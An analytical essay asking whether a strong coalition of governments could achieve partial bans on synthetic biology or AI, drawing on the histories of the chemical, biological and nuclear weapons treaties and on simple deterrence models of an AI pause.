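# Can a Strong Alliance of Governments Achieve a Partial Ban on Synthetic Biology or AI Applications?

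## What a partial ban is and how to judge whether one is achievable

A partial ban prohibits some uses or forms of a technology and allows the rest. Governments have tried this with lasers, aircraft, submarines and nuclear explosives, usually because the technology was too useful to ban entirely. They could try the same with synthetic biology or artificial intelligence (AI). Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genes, cells and organisms. For instance, a laboratory can order DNA with a chosen sequence from a company that makes it. An AI application is a use of an AI system, such as sorting job applications or steering a drone, and a single model can have many uses.

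Synthetic biology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that the same materials, knowledge or equipment can serve beneficial and harmful ends. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, which discusses both technologies, Trager (2022) notes that Dutch researchers showed in 2012 that fairly common laboratory techniques could make the deadly H5N1 influenza virus far more contagious, and that some high schools now teach the gene-editing method CRISPR. Trager adds that the same tools can bring enormous benefits, which makes them difficult to govern.

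A total ban would forfeit that benefit. In his book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, counts clean energy and cheap treatments for stubborn diseases among the gains at stake. He also argues, in a passage quoted in Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, that "attempting to ban development of new technologies is itself a risk", because stagnant societies tend to collapse. His claim about stagnant societies is sweeping, but the case against a total ban does not depend on it.

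Recent appeals to governments mostly ask for something narrower. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications" and for promoting those that serve human wellbeing. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They want mandatory testing before the release of frontier AI, the most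 capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they want UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". The text does not call for a ban, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (*Statement*, 2026).

A coalition here means the governments that agree to a ban and may press others to follow it, whether or not they are military allies. The practical questions are what such a group can prohibit and what its strength adds.

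### Four ways for a ban to be partial

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes the stages at which states can intervene against a weapon, from access to the underlying technology through production and stockpiling to use in war. A ban can be partial because it covers only some of these stages, and it can also be partial in three other ways.

- Scope: the ban covers some uses only. The international ban on blinding lasers forbids weapons designed to blind permanently, and still permits "dazzlers" that blind for a moment.
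- Stage: the ban covers research, possession or use, but not all of them. The 1907 Hague Convention forbade air raids on undefended cities and left states free to build bombers.
- Parties: the ban binds some states and not others. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves a few states with nuclear weapons while the rest promise not to acquire them.
- Time: the ban runs out. Under "Plan A", a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause frontier AI in 2035 and restart in 2040.

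A moratorium is a halt that lasts until a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Non-proliferation means keeping a capability from spreading to states that lack it, while letting states that have it keep it. It usually relies on export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Actual bans combine the dimensions. Plan A, for example, is partial in time, parties and scope.

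### What would count as success

A ban is achievable in a weak sense if governments sign a text, and in a strong sense if the activity declines. Many bans achieve only the first, so judging a case takes several measures. Four are enough: participation, compliance, durability and effect on the harm.

The test of participation in a ban is whether the states able to do the banned thing have joined, not how many states have. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who points out that a ban ratified by most of the world, but not by the states that make or use the weapon, is hard to call a success.

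People usually judge a ban first by compliance, meaning whether its members keep it, but this is also the easiest measure to misread. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted other scholars' finding that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement. But they argued that this doesn't show that the agreements changed what states do, because states write the treaties that bind them and often promise only what they would have done anyway. For example, a landlocked country could keep a promise not to have submarines without changing its behavior. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a ban can have low compliance and still be highly effective. Trager offers the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible example. The Soviet Union violated it on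 a large scale, yet Trager judges that the bans on biological and chemical weapons have probably much reduced the weapons' impact on world affairs, partly because scientists could not admit to working on them.

Durability is how long the restraint lasts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both restrained the superpowers for years and then collapsed. But how long a restraint needs to last depends on its purpose, so a five-year moratorium that ends on schedule has succeeded.

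Effect on the harm is how much worse things would have been without the ban. It is the most important of the four measures but the hardest to observe, because nobody sees the world without the treaty. Trager acknowledges this problem for biological weapons and relies instead on a plausibility argument that, without the ban, leaders willing to shock and intimidate would have used them more.

### When arms control succeeds

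Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison to the present and grouped the factors that explain their outcomes into two categories. The first is desirability, or whether states want a ban. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, a broad term that covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and threats to stability or the social order. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons. Gas has some military value, because the mere threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows troops and spoils their aim. But for most states that advantage was too small to outweigh the suffering and the prospect of retaliation in kind.

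A ban is feasible if states that want restraint can maintain it. This depends first on clear rules. Two enemies can both understand "no gas" without talking to each other, while rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances have tended to fail in wartime. States must also be able to stay within the rule. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left them exposed to even lightly armed merchantmen. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Feasibility also depends on verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. They can use inspectors, but satellites and ordinary intelligence have sometimes been enough. Finally, an agreement is more likely to succeed if it needs fewer states.

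Whether an agreement is legally binding has little effect on whether states keep it. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to reciprocity, meaning that a state holds back because it fears how others will respond if it doesn't.

AI does poorly on several of these criteria. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), compare a rule of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century rule of "no industrialization". A weapon that uses AI can look just like one that doesn't, and a state could update its weapons' software after an inspection. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit particular applications if the lines are clear and compliance can be checked. For young technologies, they advise defining a ban by intended purpose, as the laser protocol does,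 because technical thresholds go out of date.

The account has two weaknesses for this question. First, it concerns weapons, whereas governments restricting synthetic biology or AI would give up commercial and medical value as well as military value, so desirability would weigh more heavily against a ban than in any of the historical cases. Second, it has no measure of how much each factor matters. It attributes the failure to control submarine warfare to complicated rules, but the American–Soviet missile treaties succeeded despite complicated rules. Its explanation is that only two parties had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. That may well be right, but with this many factors, some combination will fit almost any outcome, and only comparisons across many treaties can separate their effects.

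### A condition for keeping a ban

Reciprocity and verification fit together in a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose a state that has joined a ban considers breaking it in secret. The violation brings a gain G: a weapon, a commercial lead, a scientific first. The other parties discover it with probability p. If they do, the state pays a penalty S, such as sanctions or lost trade, and suffers a further loss R, because the others drop their own restraint and it must now face rivals who do the banned thing too. If compliance counts as zero, the expected value of cheating is G − p(S + R). The state keeps the ban if

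G < p(S + R), or equivalently p > G / (S + R).

If G = 10, S = 20 and R = 10, in any unit, then p, the chance of discovery, must exceed 10/30, or one in three. Changing one term at a time shows how much each one affects this threshold.

| Change | G | S | R | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1/3 |
| Double the penalty | 10 | 40 | 10 | 1/5 |
| Halve the gain | 5 | 20 | 10 | 1/6 |
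| Others would not resume | 10 | 20 | 0 | 1/2 |
| No penalty | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 (impossible) |

Halving the gain from cheating deters it more than doubling the penalty does. In the last row, no inspectorate could deter cheating, because even a violator certain to be caught would lose no more than it gained.

The same inequality applies to firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for a company under Indian data-protection law, with illustrative figures of 100 million rupees a year for compliance, a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. With these figures, a joint probability of breach and detection of about 3% is enough to make the company comply. States face no such schedule of fines. S is whatever penalty other governments are willing to impose, which often hurts them too, so much of the deterrence has to come from R.

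The threat of a renewed race can be enough to deter cheating, even without an outside penalty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause frontier AI, though each may secretly advance. A country caught in time returns to the race. In the worked example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each side, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Undetected cheating therefore gains 0.7 over mutual restraint, while getting caught lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, not as estimates.

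The game shows three things that the inequality alone does not. Detection has to come early enough for a response, so p is the chance of discovery *in time*. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee safety, because at the 32% threshold a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. And monitoring costs money, so neither side will accept more of it than its gain from restraint can cover. Gan leaves out another drawback of monitoring that Lamberth and Scharre stress. Inspections reassure a rival, but they also show it where one's own forces are vulnerable.

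### What an alliance can change

A strong coalition can change every term, though some more easily than others. It raises p by pooling intelligence and paying for inspectors. It raises S roughly in proportion to its economic weight, if its members are willing to bear their share of the cost.

R is trickier because it depends on a believable threat to resume the banned activity. In Gan's game, the threat works only because the injured country does better by restarting than by waiting. If members don't want to do the banned activity themselves, as with a pathogen too dangerous for anyone to use, R is close to zero and the ban must rely on penalties.

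*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is most stable when defecting first adds least to a party's chance of winning the race. A coalition can help reduce that advantage by sharing the benefits of permitted uses. But the more faithfully everyone else holds back, the more a lone violator may gain.

None of this affects a holdout, a state that stays outside the ban and can still pursue the banned activity. The economist Scott Barrett observes that treaties are voluntary in two senses, since a state need not join and, if it does, might not be forced to comply. Because a holdout has promised nothing, it can work openly instead of hiding as a cheating member must, so better detection doesn't solve the problem. It also benefits from the members' restraint without restraining itself, unless they make their restraint conditional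 on its own. A holdout will join when the benefits of membership, plus the penalties it would avoid by joining, exceed the value of the activity it would give up.

Enforcement therefore means penalizing both states that break a ban and states that refuse to join it. Heavier penalties for members discourage cheating but also make membership less attractive, so a coalition that punishes only its own members may get compliance from them while many other states stay out. Trager, with nuclear weapons in mind, proposes letting a few powerful states keep a dangerous weapons technology, which gives them a reason to police its spread, and offering security guarantees to states that forgo it. He starts from the premise that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." If so, a coalition will find it hardest to recruit the states whose membership matters most.

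### Chokepoints and delay

A coalition can sometimes enforce a ban without the holdouts' consent. If the banned activity needs an input that few suppliers control (a chokepoint), such as advanced chips or synthetic DNA, the suppliers' governments can restrict the activity everywhere by restricting that input. The Next Web (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Together, the two governments would cover about 90% of it, though owning existing machines doesn't mean controlling the supply of new ones. Lamberth and Scharre note that chip controls can tolerate some leakage, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and smuggling in a few isn't enough. The controls are less effective after training, because a finished model needs far less computing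 power to run and anyone who obtains a copy can pass it on.

Without a chokepoint, a coalition that halts an activity delays it only until outsiders catch up, and not at all if they already have the technique. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimated the delay at around six months if the United States halts alone and probably a couple of years if the United States and China both halt without global enforcement.

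The delay can be longer than the lead, and Gan shows why. An outsider that keeps pace with the leaders does so partly by its own research and partly by borrowing from them. When the leaders stop, there is less and less left to borrow as the gap closes. If u is the ratio of borrowed progress to own progress at the moment of the halt, and the outsider's own research runs at a steady speed, then

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

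An outsider that borrows nothing takes exactly as long as the lead to catch up. If four-fifths of its progress comes from borrowing, u = 4 and the ratio of catch-up time to lead is about 2, so the outsider needs about a year to close a six-month lead.

The time an outsider needs to catch up shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and an outsider that starts later has better machines. In Gan's fuller model, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the gap in capability stays the same. A coalition relying on its lead would have to detect and respond to a breakout twice as fast in the third year as in the first.

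## Biological and chemical weapons, banned without and with inspectors

Nearly every government has joined two treaties that outlaw whole classes of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 parties and no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties and a standing inspectorate in The Hague. Both have mostly the same members and allow the underlying science to be used for other purposes, so comparing them is about as close as arms control gets to an experiment on what inspectors add. The comparison is rough because the treaties come from different decades and biology is harder to inspect than chemistry.

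### Gas warfare and the first bans

The first modern ban on gas was narrow. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in 1899, banned only the use of projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas. It applied in wars among the parties and lapsed once a country outside the agreement joined either side.

Germany first tried artillery shells filled with irritants, in October 1914 and January 1915, but they had no useful effect, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, its soldiers released chlorine from pressurised containers on the ground. This did not break the declaration's express wording, which covered only projectiles, as HistoryNet points out. World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* calls this defence disingenuous, and other Hague rules already forbade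 poison in war. All sides quickly took up gas after Ypres, since none wanted to face it without being able to reply in kind. The United States had never signed the declaration, so its entry into the war in 1917 would have released all the parties from it anyway.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by prohibiting any use of gas in war, and it extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". It did not ban stockpiling, as Lena Trabucco notes in an essay for the Hoover Institution. Many states also joined with reservations, typically keeping the right to retaliate in kind and accepting no obligation towards states outside the Protocol. These reservations reduced the Protocol to something close to a mutual pledge not to use the weapons first.

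States kept that pledge mainly when the victim could retaliate. The European powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas but did not use them on each other's armies. Italy had already gassed Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own. Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used chemical and biological weapons in China. Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s.

### A ban on purposes

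The Biological Weapons Convention went further and prohibited possession. Under Article I, a party may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, or equipment designed to deliver them for hostile ends. The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms or techniques and instead judges by purpose, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may grow a lethal bacterium to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

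This makes the convention a partial ban on biology, limited by purpose. It also keeps the text from going out of date, because the ban covers any new technique used for a hostile purpose. But inspectors cannot see purpose, and a fermenter that makes vaccine looks much like one that makes a weapon. The convention also permits defensive research, for which scientists may need to handle the same agents an enemy might use.

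The negotiators knew about this problem. When Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in 1968, it conceded that verification in the normal sense was impossible. President Nixon made this easier to accept in November 1969 by renouncing biological weapons unilaterally. His administration saw little military value in them for a country with nuclear weapons, and because the United States was disarming regardless, it had less need to check on others. The Soviet Union, long hostile to foreign inspectors, dropped its demand that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons. Under the resulting treaty, a party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

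### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it was part of Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, estimated that the programme employed around 60,000 people at its peak.

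The outside world had one strong hint of the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the programme's eventual exposure to defectors and counts the case as a failure of a treaty that relied on self-reporting. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

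Suspicion of the United States was one Soviet motive. Some officials, including Alibek, later said they had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. Inspections can catch cheats and also reassure a suspicious government that it isn't the only one keeping its word, but the convention provided for none.

Later visits did not settle the matter either. Under a 1992 arrangement with Russia, American and British experts visited some former Biopreparat sites, and Russians visited sites in the West. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s and never included the Russian military's own biological facilities.

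### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. Its core was declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. By July 2001 the chairman had a 218-page compromise text. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) records that speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states endorsed the text as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said that no amendment could make it acceptable.

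*U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), from the State Department's International Information Programs, gives the full American case against the protocol. Ambassador Donald Mahley argued that negotiators had copied a model from chemical weapons control that didn't fit biological weapons. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so finding an undeclared plant is grounds for suspicion. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could contribute to a weapon, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would have covered a nearly random selection of them and sent visitors to a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Visitors might also learn commercial secrets or details of American biodefence, the most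 extensive programme that any participant had described.

Invented figures can illustrate the point about randomness. Suppose that a country declares 5% of its relevant sites, that visitors see a tenth of those each year, and that they recognise a weapons laboratory half the time. The chance of exposing one randomly placed secret laboratory is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25%, a year. Over ten years it is about 2.5%, far below the one-in-three chance needed to deter cheating in the starting example of the previous section. If the visits were independent, a programme spread over 40 sites would face a chance of about 63% over the same ten years, so random visits would be much more likely to expose a programme on the Soviet scale than a small one.

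Mahley's objection is weaker against investigations, because these would begin with a specific suspicion. An intelligence report or a cluster of strange deaths, like the one at Sverdlovsk, gives inspectors a place to look. He was probably right that the protocol could not verify compliance in the ordinary sense, but its supporters only wanted a government planning to cheat to be unsure of getting away with it.

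It is uncertain whether the protocol would have survived without the American veto. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the text. They also report that Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, and that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated its biological weapons policy, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. But other governments had demands that the Western states were unlikely to meet. Mahley quoted one delegation as insisting that separate export control regimes "have to be dissolved" for parties once the protocol took effect.

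The other states could have finished the text without the United States, but most chose not to try. The negotiating group worked by consensus, and a biological weapons regime would have been obviously incomplete without the country with the largest declared biodefence effort.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

For two decades after 2001, the parties barely discussed verification as a group. A review conference in 2022 created a working group to discuss it and six other subjects. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), part of analyst Richard Guthrie's running record of the meetings, describes broad support in August 2025 for another body that would spend 20 days a year on compliance and verification. The secretariat estimated that this body would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the convention's annual budget. That implies a total budget of about $2 million, compared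 with around €80 million for the chemical inspectorate.

The next month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a meaningful opportunity for those who want a stronger treaty. But the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and no policy paper followed, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a veteran observer of the talks. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December, American officials listed ways AI could help, such as filling in reporting forms, flagging worrying research and screening DNA orders. The lead speaker mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI.

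That month's session closed with about half of the draft report agreed, and Russia's procedural objections cut the annual meeting of the parties to a single day. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and one last week of talks was due on 7–11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding".

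A working inspectorate is further off than the percentage suggests. The report still needs consensus, so any delegation can block all of it, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. The hardest dispute is about trade. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might contribute to weapons. Even a full agreement would only recommend new advisory bodies and more talks on verification to a review conference in 2027. In December 2025, delegates estimated that a new organisation for the convention would be at least a decade away.

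### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same kind of purpose test. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. But the drafters added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit. The purpose test also covers chemicals that are not on the lists.

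| Schedule | Which chemicals | Main limit on members | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and close precursors with almost no civilian use | One tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection | None |
| 2 | Chemicals of concern with modest commercial uses | Declaration and inspection above set quantities | None since 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk but that can also serve weapons | Declaration and inspection above higher quantities | Only with an end-use certificate from the buyer's government |

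A state must declare its stockpiles and weapons plants within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its relevant industry every year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction of every declared stockpile. They also make routine visits to civilian plants, more than 200 in an ordinary year, to check the declarations.

For undeclared sites, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can come at 12 hours' notice and that the accused state has no right to refuse. The power is weaker in practice. American law allows the president to turn away a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and no member requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence,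 and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Governments have preferred to invite the OPCW to examine attacks on their own soil.

The trade limits in the last column of the table are aimed at holdouts. A country that stayed out would lose access to chemicals that its factories might want, and one that made such chemicals would lose customers. In 1997 American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the chemical treaty, warning that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate consented five days before the treaty took effect. Other considerations also moved senators, but the trade penalty put a powerful industry on the side of a ban. Commercial pressure worked against the biological protocol, because American drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants. Trade limits have not persuaded every holdout to join. Egypt and North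 Korea never signed the chemical treaty, and Israel signed but never ratified it.

### What the inspectors destroyed, and what they missed

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of it. Both missed the original 2007 destruction deadline and an extension to 2012. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical munition on 7 July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated a whole category of declared weapons on this scale under international inspection.

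A country may not declare all its weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a nerve agent attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of civilians and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the following year foreign ships carried the most dangerous of them away for destruction. But the government had kept some back. Investigators later found that its forces had carried out further attacks with chlorine and with a nerve agent, including one at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 that killed more than 80 people.

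The members' response was slow, and Russia, Syria's ally, resisted it. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW investigation. Other members then turned to the OPCW's own conference, where no member has a veto, and in 2018 voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The United States struck Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France, without UN authorisation. None of this removed the hidden stocks. Inspectors got wide access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need checking.

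In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman died that summer after handling a discarded container of the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and none of the schedules listed them. They were still illegal, because the purpose test covers any poison meant for killing. More than 20 countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats in total, and in 2019 the members added the group to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules. The next year someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent, so neither the expulsions nor the listing had ended such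 attacks.

In Ukraine the weapons have mostly been cruder. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. In reports from 2024 and 2025, OPCW teams confirmed a riot control agent in samples from the front, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces were using such agents, along with a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive soldiers out of fortified positions. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in 2025 that the practice had become widespread. Russia denies this too. Western governments imposed sanctions, and Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 vote. But the members did not suspend Russia's voting rights after Salisbury, though they later suspended those of Syria, a weaker and more isolated member that the coalition found much easier to discipline.

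### Useless weapons or effective treaties

Governments may have given up these weapons because they had little use for them. Gas caused only about one in a hundred military deaths in the First World War, and soldiers soon had masks. Nixon renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty. Trabucco argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. If so, the two conventions succeeded because the weapons they banned had little military importance.

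This explains a lot, but some facts don't fit. The Soviet government is unlikely to have employed tens of thousands of people on weapons it thought useless. The United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987, only six years before it signed the convention, so at least some American planners still wanted them. Gas is also useful against people without masks, as Iraq and Syria both showed. Yet most governments did not keep a stockpile for use against rebels or weaker neighbours, though they could have.

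The effects of the taboo and the inspections are also hard to separate. States that use these weapons deny it, which suggests that they expect exposure to harm them. Denial also limits the scale of use, since an army can't openly train and equip itself for a weapon it claims not to have. But these states may fear air strikes and sanctions more than disgrace. The taboo also existed before the inspectors did, and it did not protect the Iranians from Iraq's chemical attacks.

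Russia comes closest to a direct comparison of the two treaties, because the same state belonged to both. The Soviet Union expanded a secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades after joining the biological treaty. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the chemical treaty and destroyed them while international inspectors watched. This suggests that inspections help, although the Cold War had ended in between and Western governments helped pay for the destruction. The 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury also showed that Russia had kept a chemical weapons capability that routine inspections were unlikely to find.

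The most likely explanation is that low military value made the great powers willing to disarm and inspections let them do it without trusting each other. Under the biological treaty, violations had almost no chance of being discovered, and other members were not going to rearm in response to one. The treaty therefore relied almost entirely on governments seeing little to gain from the weapons, and nothing in it stopped one government that disagreed.

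By the four measures, both treaties have nearly universal participation and have lasted for decades without a withdrawal. The chemical treaty has the better record on compliance, at least for large stockpiles, and its effect is easier to see because the destroyed stockpiles were weighed. The biological treaty's effect has to be inferred. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That is plausible, but fear of infecting one's own troops and the availability of better weapons would also have limited that spread.

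### Engineered organisms

The biological convention applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers an engineered pathogen made as a weapon, including one that nobody has thought of yet. It does not prohibit making dangerous organisms for peaceful reasons. The Dutch experiments that made H5N1 influenza more contagious were compatible with it, because the researchers' purpose was to prepare for a pandemic. The convention therefore allows an organism that could cause a catastrophe if it escaped, as long as its makers have a credible peaceful purpose and keep only as much of it as that purpose justifies. Banning the creation of such an organism would need a different rule, based on the hazard instead of the intention.

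The chemical convention also applies to part of synthetic biology, because it covers toxic chemicals regardless of how they are made. A poison made by engineered yeast has the same status as one from a conventional reactor, and Schedule 1 already includes two toxins that occur in nature. But a microbe that harms people by infecting them is outside the convention's schedules and inspections. Biotechnology companies will increasingly make chemicals in the kind of fermenters that Mahley considered impossible to catalogue, so inspectors under the chemical convention could have the same problem.

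Neither treaty gives governments a reliable way to keep up with the science. The biological convention has no standing scientific body. At the August 2026 session, the chairman pointed to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), endorsed by organisations from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere, proposes that governments consider a mechanism for giving the parties expert advice on such developments. The draft report includes a scientific review body, but delegates are still negotiating how to choose its experts.

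## Nuclear weapons, limited by a few powerful states

Governments gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they expected little military benefit from them. Nuclear weapons are far more useful to a state that fears attack, and none of the five governments that had tested one by 1967 has given them up. Those governments have tried to stop the weapons from spreading while letting other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the early 1960s. That makes the effort to stop their spread the strongest precedent for a few powerful governments limiting a dual-use technology worldwide.

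Nuclear weapons technology is easier to control than most because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large and unusual plants to produce. Rosenthal and Stern's *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (2019), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, describes getting this material as the most difficult step in making a bomb. Most of the measures below are therefore meant to control it.

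### The Baruch Plan

American officials first proposed putting the material under international ownership. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 called for a UN authority that would own all uranium mining, refining and production, run its own reactors and supply fuel to national power stations. A government would break the rules just by having an enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to guess what it meant to do with one. An account of the plan in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection attributes the support for this radical idea to the shock of the recent war, the widespread belief that the next one would destroy whole cities, and campaigning by atomic scientists.

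Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, a treaty under which states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and work out controls afterwards.

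Neither government would move first because each step was hard to undo. If the United States disarmed and then found that the Soviet Union was cheating, it would have lost its only counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. If the Soviet Union stopped its bomb project and opened its territory to foreigners, and the Americans then found a reason to delay, it would have revealed where its industry was and would face a permanent American monopoly. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

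The Baruch Plan might have failed even if its steps had come in a different order. After scrapping its bombs, the United States would still have known how to build more, and inspectors could not have removed that advantage. Stalin already had a crash programme and spies inside the American one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### The test bans

By the late 1950s the superpowers were exploding ever larger bombs in the open air, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal moratorium on testing from late 1958. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961 and soon afterwards set off the largest nuclear explosion ever, about 50 megatons.

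Talks on a complete test ban stalled over inspections. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests without inspections because wind carried the debris across borders, where aircraft could collect it. Small underground tests were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on the seismometers of the time. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, saying more would amount to spying.

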